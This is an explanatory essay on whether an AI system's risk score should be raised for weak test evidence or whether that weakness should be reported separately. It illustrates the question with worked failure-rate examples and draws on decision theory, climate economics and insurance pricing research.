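# Should ignorance raise a risk score or be reported separately from it?

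## What is the difference between raising a risk score and reporting ignorance beside it?

A risk score is a number or grade that combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Developers, regulators and companies that buy AI systems use these scores to decide which systems may go into service and with what safeguards, and they often need the scores before anyone has tested the systems much. Suppose a new system has handled 300 trial requests without a failure, and an assessor thinks 300 is too few. The assessor can produce a combined score by raising the risk score to account for the missing evidence, with a larger increase when there is less evidence. Alternatively, the assessor can produce a two-part report, which keeps the score at the best estimate and states beside it how weak the evidence is.

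A combined score gives a decision-maker one figure to act on and rewards developers for testing more. A two-part report shows whether a bad rating comes from observed failures or from too few tests, which require different remedies.

### Risk, chance variation and ignorance

*Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) quotes a nearly identical definition from the European Union's AI Act, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Neither official definition includes how much the assessor knows.

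*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the severity of consequences together with uncertainty about them. It takes this definition from risk science, a field that took shape in the 1980s after debates about hazards such as nuclear power. People who accept this definition will find it natural to include ignorance in the rating, while those who define risk as probability times harm will see ignorance as a property of the estimate. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "risk" means, but assessors using either definition still have to decide what to report.

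The word "uncertainty" covers both chance variation and ignorance. Chance variation remains even when the assessor knows the true failure rate. For example, if a system fails on exactly one request in 300, nobody can tell which request it will be. Ignorance is a lack of knowledge, and learning more could in principle reduce it. The technical literature calls chance variation aleatory uncertainty and ignorance epistemic uncertainty.

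Assessors also need to separate likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence is a judgement of how strong the evidence behind an estimate is. Two assessors can give a failure the same likelihood when one has years of records and the other has only an afternoon's tests. Climate scientists, for example, use separate vocabularies for likelihood and confidence.

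A case that Wilson and colleagues re-analysed shows how much ignorance can survive a large body of data. Language models had ranked the résumés of equally qualified candidates whose names signalled different races and genders. For one model, comparing white and Black men, the researchers counted a screening as discriminatory when the less favoured group's selection rate fell below 80% of the other group's. This happened in 55% of screenings, and resampling the data gave a narrow range, from 54.1% to 56.7%. They then moved the threshold from 80% to 66.6%, a figure that rests on statistical significance, and the share dropped to 21%. More screenings would not settle which threshold marks real harm. (The researchers class the narrow sampling range as chance variation. More data would shrink it, so it fits the definition of ignorance better.)

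The border between the two kinds of uncertainty is less clear than textbooks suggest. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, reviewed the definitions and found that they contradict one another even in simple cases. In one case, the evidence leaves only two hypotheses, that an event always happens and that it never happens. Researchers who measure ignorance by how far the remaining hypotheses disagree will call it maximal, while those who measure it by how many hypotheses remain will call it close to zero.

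Whether ignorance is "reducible" also depends on which data the assessor can get. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a construction in which a hidden switch has two positions. On one type of question, the correct answers are coin flips regardless of the switch's position. On another type, the answer is the switch's position. A million examples of the first type leave an observer exactly as ignorant about the second type as before, while a single example of the second type removes that ignorance completely. Young therefore distinguishes ignorance that more of the same data can reduce from ignorance that only data from a different source can reduce. Laboratory tests of AI face this problem in practice. NIST warns that measurements in a controlled environment may differ from the risks that emerge in real use.

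### Three systems with different test records

A simple example, with these complications set aside, shows what is at stake. Assume that every trial resembles real use, that trials are independent and that all failures are equally severe, so that the failure rate can stand for the risk. Three systems have been through testing, with these results:

| System | Failures in trials | Observed rate | Mean estimate | 95% upper bound |
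|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 in 30,000 | 0% | about 0.003% | about 0.01% |
| B | 0 in 300 | 0% | about 0.33% | about 0.99% |
| C | 100 in 30,000 | about 0.33% | about 0.34% | about 0.39% |

The last two columns depend on a prior, which is how plausible each possible failure rate was before testing. The table uses a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. Test results then make the rates that fit them more plausible. The mean is the average of all possible rates, each weighted by its plausibility after the tests. The upper bound is set so that the true rate has only a 5% probability of exceeding it.

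If System B's true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^300. That chance is 37% for a system that fails once in 300 requests, 5% for one that fails once in 100, and about one in five million for one that fails once in 20. High rates therefore lose nearly all their weight relative to low ones. Scaled so that the total plausibility is 1, the weight on each rate p is 301 × (1 − p)^300, and the average of p under these weights is 1/302, or about 0.33%. Laplace's rule of succession is a shortcut to this average, which equals the number of failures plus one, divided by the number of trials plus two.

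The upper bound u is the rate with 5% of the weight above it. It solves (1 − u)^301 = 0.05, which gives u = 1 − 0.05^(1/301), or about 0.99%. After a clean record, dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer, here 1%.

B and C have almost the same mean failure rate, so someone who cared only about the expected number of failures over many uses would hardly distinguish them. They differ in how much the assessor knows. The central 90% of the probability puts C's true rate between about 0.28% and 0.39%, and B's between about 0.02% and 0.99%. There is about a 64% chance that B is the safer of the two, but its mean is as high as C's because it could also be much worse. The means differ by only a hundredth of a percentage point, so if an assessor rates B and C differently on these figures, that gap cannot be much of the reason. The pair is therefore a good test of whether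 ignorance deserves weight of its own.

A and B both have clean records, but B's mean is about a hundred times higher because its 300 trials cannot rule out rates that A's 30,000 trials can. B's estimate therefore already reflects its limited testing before anyone adds a penalty for it.

The near-tie between B and C depends on the prior. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates close to 0 and 100%. It halves B's mean, to about 0.17%, and barely changes C's. B's sensitivity to the prior is a sign that the evidence about B is weak.

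### Why "unknown" means neither 50% nor zero

Of the two figures people may be tempted to give a danger nobody has measured, zero is the easier to reject, because even a clean test record doesn't show that the risk is zero. As the calculation for B showed, a system that fails once in 300 requests on average has a better than one-in-three chance of completing 300 trials without failing. An untested system has had no trials in which it could fail.

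The uniform prior gives a mean of exactly 50% before the first trial. That figure looks more neutral, but it comes from the prior and contains no information about the system. Assigning 50% to every unknown possibility also leads to contradiction. For example, the system's first serious failure might be a leak of private data, a wrong drug dose or a deleted file. If each has a probability of 50%, the total is 150%. Giving each a third corrects the total, but if somebody then splits "leak of private data" into medical and financial records, each share changes even though nobody has learned anything about the system.

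Zanotti and colleagues describe a realistic case of this kind. Once people know that a general-purpose model can write code, they can foresee that someone will trick it into writing malware. It is unclear how to assign a probability to this before the model is widely used. Giving a range, such as "between 1% and 30%", is sometimes more honest than giving a single value, but sometimes even the range would be made up.

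NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) states that being unable to measure an AI risk properly does not imply that the system poses either a high or a low risk. The framework is under revision, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked for some of the changes, but the point holds whatever the new version contains. That reasoning is compatible with a rule that treats unmeasured systems as dangerous until someone tests them, provided that whoever adopts the rule defends it as a policy for acting under ignorance, not as a finding about the system.

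### Four ways to write the rating

An assessor can rate B and C in four ways. The ratings below use the figures from the example, with the upper bound representing the several methods of building ignorance into a score.

| Practice | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|
| Leave ignorance out | 0% | 0.33% |
| Build it into the score | 0.99% | 0.39% |
| Report it separately | 0.33%, weak evidence | 0.34%, strong evidence |
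| Show a best estimate and a visible margin | 0.33%, with a margin up to 0.99% | 0.34%, with a margin up to 0.39% |

Leaving ignorance out means rating the system on its observed record, or on some other basis that doesn't account for how much it has been tested. This puts B level with A and ahead of C. The practice is common. Wilson and colleagues examined 28 sets of published results on the fairness of AI hiring tools and found that 21 (75%) gave figures with no measure of variability. In their initial review of the underlying studies, they found none that expressed ignorance formally.

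Some schemes rate a system mainly by what it could do. In November 2026 the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, published a framework for examining banks' use of AI. In the framework's overarching principle, the OCC suggests classifying a system by the potential consequences of failure, the agency the bank transfers to it and the degree of human oversight. The strength of the evidence about the system is not one of those criteria, and the framework covers testing separately, under assurance.

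An assessor can build ignorance into the score in several ways. One is to multiply the best estimate by a penalty factor, so that a factor of three turns B's 0.33% into 1%. Using the upper bound has a similar effect and needs no arbitrary factor, although the assessor still has to choose a 95% bound over a 90% or 99% one. A worst-case default is blunter and gives the worst grade to any system with fewer than, say, 1,000 trials until more results come in. All of these methods can reverse the ranking from the observed record, and B now looks more dangerous than C. If a company refuses every system that scores above 0.5%, B passes on its mean and fails on its upper bound, while C passes on both.

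A combined score omits the reason for the rating. A system with 268 failures in 30,000 trials has an upper bound of about 0.99%, the same as B, which has never failed. The assessor knows the first system well, and it fails nearly once in a hundred requests. Someone who receives only the figure 0.99% cannot tell whether to order repairs or more tests.

Separate reporting keeps that information but leaves the decision-maker to work out what "weak evidence" should change. A visible margin is a compromise. The assessor adds an allowance for ignorance to the best estimate and shows both, so a cautious reader can act on the total and another reader can subtract the allowance.

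In practice, the four can be hard to separate. Wilson and colleagues propose an AI Risk Report Card with separate boxes for severity, chance variation and ignorance, which looks like a two-part report with an extra part. But the card also carries an overall rating, and the résumé-screening model is rated "very high risk" on the grounds of "moderate harm and high uncertainty". The ranking criteria in their appendix list moderate consequences with weak knowledge as an example of *moderate* risk. The higher grade is defensible only if the most lopsided screenings count as potentially extreme consequences, and this explanation is missing from the card. A reader who sees "very high risk" and then treats the "high uncertainty" box as grounds for further caution counts the same ignorance twice.

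## Does expected harm already rise when less is known?

Systems A and B both have clean records, but B's expected harm is higher because it has had fewer trials. B and C are harder to compare because their means are almost equal, and whether knowing less raises expected harm depends on how the damage adds up.

### One use and many uses

An expected-utility maximiser, the standard rational agent in decision theory, values each option at the probability-weighted average of its possible outcomes. If the agent doesn't know a system's failure rate, it averages over the possible rates as well.

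Suppose one system is known to fail at a rate of 1 in 300, while another either never fails or fails at a rate of 2 in 300, with equal probability. The chance that the second system fails on its next use is half of 2/300, or 1/300, the same as for the first. Only the mean failure rate matters for a single use, so the agent is practically indifferent between B, at 0.33%, and C, at 0.34%. The mean is also all that matters over many uses if every failure adds the same amount of harm.

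The spread matters when failures do not all add the same harm. Over 300 uses, both systems have one failure on average. The system with the known rate has a 63% chance of at least one failure. The system with the unknown rate has a 43% chance, because in half of the cases it never fails and in the other half it fails twice on average. If the first failure does all the damage, the system with the unknown rate is the better choice. If damage grows with the square of the number of failures, so that two failures are four times as bad as one, the system with the unknown rate is worse, with an average damage of about 3 against about 2.

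The general rule behind this is Jensen's inequality, which Johan Jensen proved in 1906. If each extra unit of something does more damage than the one before, the average damage over a spread of values is higher than the damage at the average value. It is lower if each extra unit does less damage than the one before.

B and C behave in the same way over 300 uses:

| Over 300 uses | System B | System C |
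|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Chance of at least one | 50% | 63% |
| Chance of at least two | 25% | 27% |
| Chance of at least three | 12% | 8% |
| Chance of at least four | 6% | 2% |
| Chance of at least five | 3% | 0.4% |

B's figures are averages over its possible failure rates, p, weighted using its test record. The chance of 300 further clean uses is the average of (1 − p)^300, which is 301/601, or about 50%. Each higher number of failures is about half as likely as the one before. C's probabilities fall much faster because one failure barely changes an estimate based on 30,000 trials, whereas one failure by B suggests that its true rate may be high, which makes a second more likely.

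Ignorance about B therefore lowers expected harm if the first failure does all the damage, as when a system leaks a secret and further leaks do no more harm. It raises expected harm if damage grows faster than the number of failures. For example, a clinic might catch and treat one wrong prescription in a week but not five. If damage grows with the square of the number of failures, B's expected damage is about 2.95 and C's is about 2.04.

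This assumes that nobody intervenes. If an operator withdraws a system at its first failure, the lower rows of the table don't apply, and B is the safer choice. The lower rows still apply in full when failures come too fast to stop or the damage shows only later.

### Climate damage and the spread of estimates

Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues applied Jensen's inequality to global warming in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* (2014). The unknown quantity is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Economic models generally assume that damage accelerates as temperature rises, and the researchers used the square of the warming as a simple stand-in for damage. They held the mean sensitivity at 3°C and increased the standard deviation, a measure of spread, from 0.5°C to 2.5°C.

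The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the square of the standard deviation. Expected damage should therefore rise from 9.25 to 15.25 in arbitrary units, and the simulation gave 9.27 and 14.83. The chance of more than 5°C of warming rose from 0.06% to 14.5%. The chance of less than 2°C also rose, from about 1% to 42.5%, but when damage accelerates with warming, the milder outcomes reduce expected damage by less than the hotter ones increase it.

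In their sea-level example, uncertainty about the rise means the dikes must be higher. If planners are certain the sea will rise by half a metre, they can keep the flood risk constant by raising the dikes half a metre. If that estimate has a standard deviation of 0.36 metres, which was about the real figure at the time, they need to raise them roughly a metre. This is because the expected number of floods in the underlying model grows exponentially with sea level, so a rise above the estimate adds more floods than an equal shortfall removes.

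Lewandowsky and colleagues conclude that any appeal to uncertainty is a reason for more concern about unabated emissions. The mathematics supports this as long as damage accelerates and the mean stays fixed. Their argument about expert disagreement is less persuasive. They hold the experts' average probability of crossing a temperature threshold at 20% and show that high estimates, such as 50%, become more common as disagreement grows. But the overall probability is still 20%, so someone who cares only about that event is in the same position as someone choosing between B and C for a single use.

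They also infer that research that narrows the uncertainty will lower the expected damage from unabated warming. It will if the mean stays at 3°C, but research can move the mean too. Averaged over all the possible findings, expected damage under unchanged emissions stays the same. Research is useful because people can act on what they learn. Similarly, another 30,000 trials could show that B is nearly as safe as A, or that it is worse than C. Before anyone runs them, the average of B's possible new means is still 0.33%, so a developer who tests more can expect a narrower estimate but not a lower mean.

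### The dismal theorem

In the examples so far, ignorance changes expected harm by a moderate factor. Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that ignorance can make expected harm grow without limit, a result he called the dismal theorem.

His argument starts from the tails of a probability distribution, which hold the extreme outcomes. If an analyst knows the width of a bell curve, or normal distribution, extreme outcomes quickly become so improbable that the analyst can ignore them. But estimating the width from a finite number of observations means averaging over many bell curves, some of them very wide. The average is a Student's t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has fat tails, meaning the probability of an extreme outcome shrinks much more slowly. More observations thin the tails, but no finite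 number makes them as thin as those of the bell curve, because extreme events are too rare for anyone to learn their frequency from experience.

Expected harm also depends on how much people lose in a catastrophe. Economists commonly assume that an extra dollar of consumption is worth more to people the poorer they are. Relative risk aversion measures how steeply that worth rises as consumption falls. If it is two, which Weitzman considers plausible, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved.

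Weitzman (2013), in *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon*, gives a version that can be worked by hand. With risk aversion of two, a possible catastrophe adds to the value of cutting emissions in proportion to its probability divided by the consumption that would remain. Suppose a catastrophe that cuts consumption tenfold n times over has a probability proportional to 1/n⁴. Going from n = 5 to n = 10 makes the catastrophe 16 times less likely but leaves 100,000 times less consumption, so its contribution grows more than 6,000-fold. Worse catastrophes contribute still more, so the sum has no limit.

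The economist Nordhaus (2009) replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that the theorem needs conditions that many uncertain situations don't meet, and he developed the reply in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010). One condition is that the loss becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. A society that reasoned this way would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^20, and no real society behaves like that.

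Fat tails also make expected losses infinite only if they are fat enough relative to risk aversion. Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. From the shape of the tail, he estimated that expected losses would become infinite only if risk aversion were at least about four, which is higher than economists normally observe. This evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests, because it covers wars and economic collapses in single countries, whereas the theorem concerns unprecedented worldwide losses. His own estimates also show a fatter tail for the very worst declines.

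Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem does not include policy. A decision should depend on how much harm an action would prevent. Even if the expected loss from asteroids were infinite, it would not affect what a government should do if nothing could stop the largest ones.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered the first version of the reply. He accepted that analysts can easily remove the infinity, for example by capping the loss or cutting off the distribution. But the result is a large finite number that depends heavily on where they set the cap or cutoff, and they have little evidence for choosing one place over another. He also doubted that people could wait for signs of disaster and then correct course, since about 35% of any carbon dioxide added to the atmosphere is still there after a century. By 2013 Weitzman was calling the infinite result "absurd"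 and presenting the theorem as a warning to examine the extremes.

Later evidence for the dismal theorem is mixed. In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2022) estimated how fat the tails are in three widely used models of the cost of carbon emissions. Two gave the theorem no support. The third supported it under most estimation methods when future harm was discounted at a low rate, and a set of previously published cost estimates gave it qualified support.

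The infinite result should not determine any rating, but the sensitivity Weitzman identified is real. Nordhaus illustrates a way to check for it with building rules near an earthquake fault. Planners work out how far from the fault to allow buildings if they consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance per year. They then repeat the analysis with cut-offs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the recommended distance levels off, including rarer earthquakes no longer changes it much. If it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, the recommendation depends on the choice of cut-off.

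An assessor of AI systems can run the same check. The problem can arise from the severity of failures if nobody can say how bad the worst one would be, but not from the failure rate, which cannot exceed 100%. If the risk score keeps changing with the cut-off, the assessor should state the cut-off beside the score.

### When the assessment itself may be wrong

All of these calculations assume that the analysis is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examine what happens to a very low risk estimate when that assumption might fail. An expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe has really calculated its probability on the condition that the argument is correct. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

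P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report argues that the risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion, and the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the risk is one in a thousand. The first term is then just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

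One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe a flaw in the safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. Before it opened, physicists argued that it would not destroy the Earth, partly because natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Moon or the visible stars. After it had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that nobody could have observed a universe in which their own planet had been destroyed, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. They repaired the argument, and the estimated risk was still very low.

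Extra uncertainty might lower a middling estimate as easily as raise it, but nearly any doubt raises an estimate of one in a billion, because such a low estimate has almost no room to fall. The correction therefore matters mainly for very low estimates. If the chance of a flaw adds 0.001 percentage points, it doubles an estimate of 0.001% but raises an estimate of 10% only to 10.001%.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows how likely the catastrophe is if the argument fails. If that probability were one in a million instead of the example's one in a thousand, the total would be only two in a billion. Ord and colleagues concede that this is the hardest term to estimate. They mostly use the formula in reverse, to find what someone would have to believe for the risk to be acceptable. For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, they assumed for illustration that society would accept 1,000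 expected deaths and that the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw. The probability of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument that it was.

Very small published figures can therefore be less informative than they look. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano said in a talk that the probability of the Geneva collider causing a black-hole disaster was below 10^−40. With the two one-in-a-thousand values from the example above, the total is about one in a million whether the report's own figure is 10^−9 or 10^−40. Making an argument more precise does not reduce the risk that it is wrong, but adding an independent argument helps because both would then have to fail. Mangano and Steven Giddings took this approach in their published safety analysis, which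 has three lines of argument, each covering the case in which the earlier ones fail.

The same correction changes the ratings of A and B by very different proportions. Both means rest on the assumption that the trials resemble real use. Suppose there is a 1% chance that they don't, and that either system would then fail on 10% of real requests. (Both figures are invented.) This adds about 0.1 percentage points to each mean. B rises from 0.33% to 0.43%, while A rises from 0.003% to about 0.10%, some thirty times higher. A's 30,000 trials give no protection against this error, because all of them would share it.

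### Counting the same ignorance twice

In each of these cases, expected harm already includes an allowance for ignorance because it is averaged over possible failure rates, possible damage or the possibility that an argument is flawed. An assessor who then multiplies it by a penalty factor for weak evidence counts the same ignorance twice.

Take the factor of three from the earlier example, which turns B's mean of 0.33% into 1%. The mean already allows for the chance that B's true rate is 0.5% or 0.9%. After the multiplication, B's score is about three times C's, although the two have the same expected number of failures. The comparison over 300 uses shows what expected harm would actually justify:

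| How damage adds up over 300 uses | B's expected harm as a multiple of C's |
|---|---|
| Every failure does equal harm | about 1 |
| The first failure does all the harm | about 0.8 |
| Harm grows with the square of the number of failures | about 1.5 |
| Harm occurs only if there are five or more failures | nearly 8 |

No single factor fits every row, because the right adjustment depends on both the kind of damage and the number of trials. A fixed factor of three is too high for most of these cases and too low for the last one.

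The error can also build up as a score passes through an organisation. A tester reports B's mean, a risk manager triples it because there were only 300 trials, and an executive who reads "limited testing" in the notes triples it again. The score is now 3%, but if the true rate were that high, the chance of 300 clean trials would have been about one in 10,000. Treating the 95% upper bound of 0.99% as the expected rate is a similar mistake, since the bound is deliberately set higher than the true rate is likely to be.

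An increase is legitimate when the starting figure doesn't account for ignorance. People often use "best estimate" to mean the most likely value, which can be far below the mean. For B, the most likely rate is zero, the median is 0.23% and the mean is 0.33%. An assessor who starts from either of the lower figures has to adjust upwards to reach expected harm, and multiplying won't work if the starting figure is zero. The correction for a flawed argument is also legitimate if the mean was calculated as if the argument were sound, provided that nobody has already widened the range of possible rates for the same reason. An assessor who receives a score therefore needs to know which figure it started from and which adjustments it already includes.

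Weitzman argued from the dismal theorem that when a catastrophe has no clear upper limit, ordinary expected-utility reasoning already makes people strongly averse to unknown probabilities, so a separate principle of ambiguity aversion may be unnecessary. His argument doesn't extend to a single use of B or C, because their expected harms are practically equal. Rating B as worse in that case requires a reason to dislike unknown probabilities in themselves.

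## Is it rational to give ignorance more weight than expected harm does?

Someone choosing between Systems B and C for a single use might still prefer C because its estimate rests on more evidence. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones even when the best estimates are equal. They disagree about whether it is rational.

### Ellsberg's urn

The standard example comes from the American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people neither follow the accepted rules of rational choice nor want to. In the best-known case, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and each of the other 60 is either black or yellow, but the player doesn't know how many there are of each. Someone will draw one ball. The player first chooses between betting on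 red and betting on black, and then between the last two bets in this table:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People typically prefer "red" to "black", and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, explain why no single set of probabilities fits both choices. If a player prefers "red" to "black" because red seems more likely to win, then red must be more probable than black. Yellow pays the same under the last two bets, so preferring "black or yellow" for the same reason implies that black is more probable than red, which contradicts the first choice. Both preferred bets do, however, have known chances of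 winning.

The choices also break the sure-thing principle, an axiom of the statistician Leonard Savage. It holds that if two options have the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them. Here, adding a $100 prize for yellow to both of the first two bets reverses the usual preference. Ellsberg called the behaviour deliberate and orderly, and thought a simple rule could describe it.

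Ellsberg also gave an equivalent version in which players lose $100 instead of winning it, which is closer to risk assessment. The strength of the aversion is still an open question. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the points at which people became indifferent between known and ambiguous bets, and found ambiguity aversion only as a secondary phenomenon.

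### Three rules that fit the choices

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule called maxmin expected utility. The value V of an option f is:

V(f) = min over π in Π of E_π[u(f)]

Here u(f) is how good each outcome of option f is, π is one possible assignment of probabilities, and Π is the set of assignments the person takes seriously. E_π is the average of u(f) if π is correct. The person finds each option's lowest average across the set and chooses the option for which it is highest. In the urn, "red" has a worst-case chance of winning of 1/3 and "black" has one of zero, while "black or yellow" has 2/3 and "red or yellow" has 1/3. The rule therefore produces the usual choices of "red" in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second.

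Maxmin ignores everything except the worst case. A more moderate rule, known as alpha-maxmin or the Hurwicz criterion, gives the worst case a weight α between 0 and 1 and the best case the remaining weight:

V(f) = α × (lowest E_π[u(f)]) + (1 − α) × (highest E_π[u(f)])

At α = 0.7, "black" counts as a chance of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 2/3, or 20%, which is worse than red's 33%. "Red or yellow" counts as 53%, which is worse than the 67% for "black or yellow". At α = 0.5, the player is indifferent between the two bets in each pair.

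Both rules use only the ends of the range, so a barely credible possibility at the edge counts as much as a likely one. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that uses the whole range:

V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])]

The extra term μ represents how plausible the person finds each assignment π, and the curve φ represents their attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility. If φ flattens as values rise, a drop in the average hurts more than an equal rise helps, and the person is ambiguity-averse.

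Suppose, for example, that a player thinks the 60 balls are either all black or all yellow and finds the two equally plausible, and that φ is the square root. "Black" then has average winnings of either $66.67 or $0. The square roots are 8.16 and 0, their average is 4.08, and squaring that gives about $17. "Red" is worth $33. By the same steps, "red or yellow" is worth about $62 and "black or yellow" about $67, so the player again makes the usual choices.

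The smooth rule also separates evidence from attitude to ambiguity. In the maxmin rule, as Klibanoff and colleagues point out, a wider set Π could mean that the person knows less, is more cautious, or both. If the set represents evidence alone, the person's attitude must be the most extreme possible, because maxmin is the limit of the smooth rule as ambiguity aversion becomes infinite. A combined risk score raises the same problem. If one assessor scores a system higher than another does, the reader cannot tell whether the first assessor has weaker evidence or dislikes ambiguity more.

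### What the rules do to B and C

In a risk score the worst case is the high end of the range. With a weight of 0.7 on the worst case, the central 90% ranges for B and C give these scores:

B: 0.7 × 0.99% + 0.3 × 0.017% = about 0.70%

C: 0.7 × 0.39% + 0.3 × 0.28% = about 0.36%

B now scores about twice its mean and nearly twice as high as C. The other rules give different gaps:

| Rule | System B | System C |
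|---|---|---|
| Mean (no ambiguity aversion) | 0.33% | 0.34% |
| Smooth rule, using squared failure rates | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Weighted rule, 0.7 on the worst case | 0.70% | 0.36% |
| Worst case only, within the 90% range | 0.99% | 0.39% |

For the smooth rule, the assessor squares each possible failure rate, averages the squares weighted by how plausible each rate is after the tests, and takes the square root. This resembles the earlier calculation for damage that grows with the square of the number of failures, but here the squaring represents an attitude rather than the damage, and it applies even to a single use.

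The weighted rule is a principled form of the penalty factor for weak evidence. It improves on a fixed factor by raising C's score only about 6%, since C's many observed failures give a precise estimate of its rate. System A, with no failures in 30,000 trials, gets the same multiple as B, about 2.1, because the ends of the range are in the same proportion to the mean for any long record without failures. But the absolute increase is about 0.004 percentage points for A and 0.37 for B. An assessor who multiplies by three for "few trials" and by one for "many trials" is therefore not applying this rule.

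The size of the increase depends on choices that no test can settle. Even a seemingly neutral weight of 0.5 puts B's score at the midpoint of its range, 0.50%, which is well above its mean because the range is lopsided. The weight would have to fall to about 0.32 for B's score to equal its mean. If the assessor keeps the weight at 0.7 but uses a 99% range, B's score rises to 1.22%. Using every rate that the tests have not strictly ruled out would be worse still, because a few clean trials are possible at almost any failure rate, so the worst case for both systems would be close to 100%.

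An assessor who publishes 0.70% without the range and the weight therefore mixes a finding about the system with a preference about ambiguity. A hospital and a video-game company could agree on all the evidence about B and still reasonably want different weights, since the hospital has more to lose.

### How insurers price unknown probabilities

Insurers regularly price risks whose probabilities are uncertain, so they are a useful test of whether ambiguity aversion persists among experts. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989) asked economically sophisticated people, including professional actuaries, to price insurance as buyers and as sellers. When losses were improbable, both buyers and sellers showed ambiguity aversion, and sellers showed more of it. The aversion weakened as losses became more probable, and buyers preferred ambiguity when a loss was very likely.

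Insurers could charge higher prices and still be maximizing expected utility. When an insurer covers many separate risks, an unknown probability makes several losses together more likely, as it did for B over 300 uses. An insurer averse to large losses therefore has a reason to charge more.

Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, therefore included a case in which this reason does not apply. The 469 North American actuaries who gave usable answers to their postal survey each imagined advising a computer manufacturer on the price of a warranty for a component that cost $100 to repair. The probability of a breakdown was 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Some actuaries read that experts agreed on this figure, while others read that it was their own best estimate, but that experts disagreed and they should not be at all confident in it. In one version breakdowns were independent,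 and in the other a manufacturing flaw would break either every computer or none.

When all the computers break together, there is only one uncertain event, as in a single use of B or C. Expected utility then gives the same price whether the probability is known or ambiguous, however much the insurer dislikes large losses. But the actuaries charged more under ambiguity. The ratio of expected loss to price averaged 0.60 when the probability was known and 0.36 when it was ambiguous, which corresponds to prices of about 1.7 and 2.8 times the expected loss. Six actuaries, all of whom had received an ambiguous scenario, refused to insure.

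Some respondents wrote their calculations on the questionnaire. One actuary multiplied a 35% chance of losing $100,000 by 1.25 when the probability was ambiguous, labelling the multiplier "Conf factor", and by 1 when the probability was known. Hogarth and Kunreuther found no guidance in the actuarial literature on how to choose such a factor.

Part of the increase may be a correction, if actuaries took "best estimate" to mean the most likely value and adjusted upwards to reach the mean. That would also help to explain why the effect was strongest at low probabilities in the 1989 experiments. The survey results cannot separate such a correction from a dislike of ambiguity, and no real money depended on the answers.

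Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, found the same pattern among underwriters, who decide whether to offer cover and at what price. In one scenario, an underground chemical tank had a 1% chance of a leak that would cost $1 million, so the expected loss was $10,000. These were the average premiums, excluding administrative costs:

| What the experts knew | Premium |
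|---|---|
| Probability and size of the loss both known | $17,500 |
| Size uncertain | $24,400 |
| Probability ambiguous | $27,000 |
| Probability ambiguous and size uncertain | $32,300 |

Making only the probability ambiguous raised the premium by 54%. Only 32 underwriters priced this scenario, but they also charged more under ambiguity for earthquakes and for an unnamed risk.

The researchers also interviewed reinsurers, who insure other insurers, and found that the kind of ignorance mattered. If experts disagreed or the risk was unfamiliar, reinsurers said they would probably offer cover at a higher price. If they lacked important information or couldn't tell how good their information was, they tended to refuse cover at any price. They had a practical reason to refuse, since the customer might know what they didn't.

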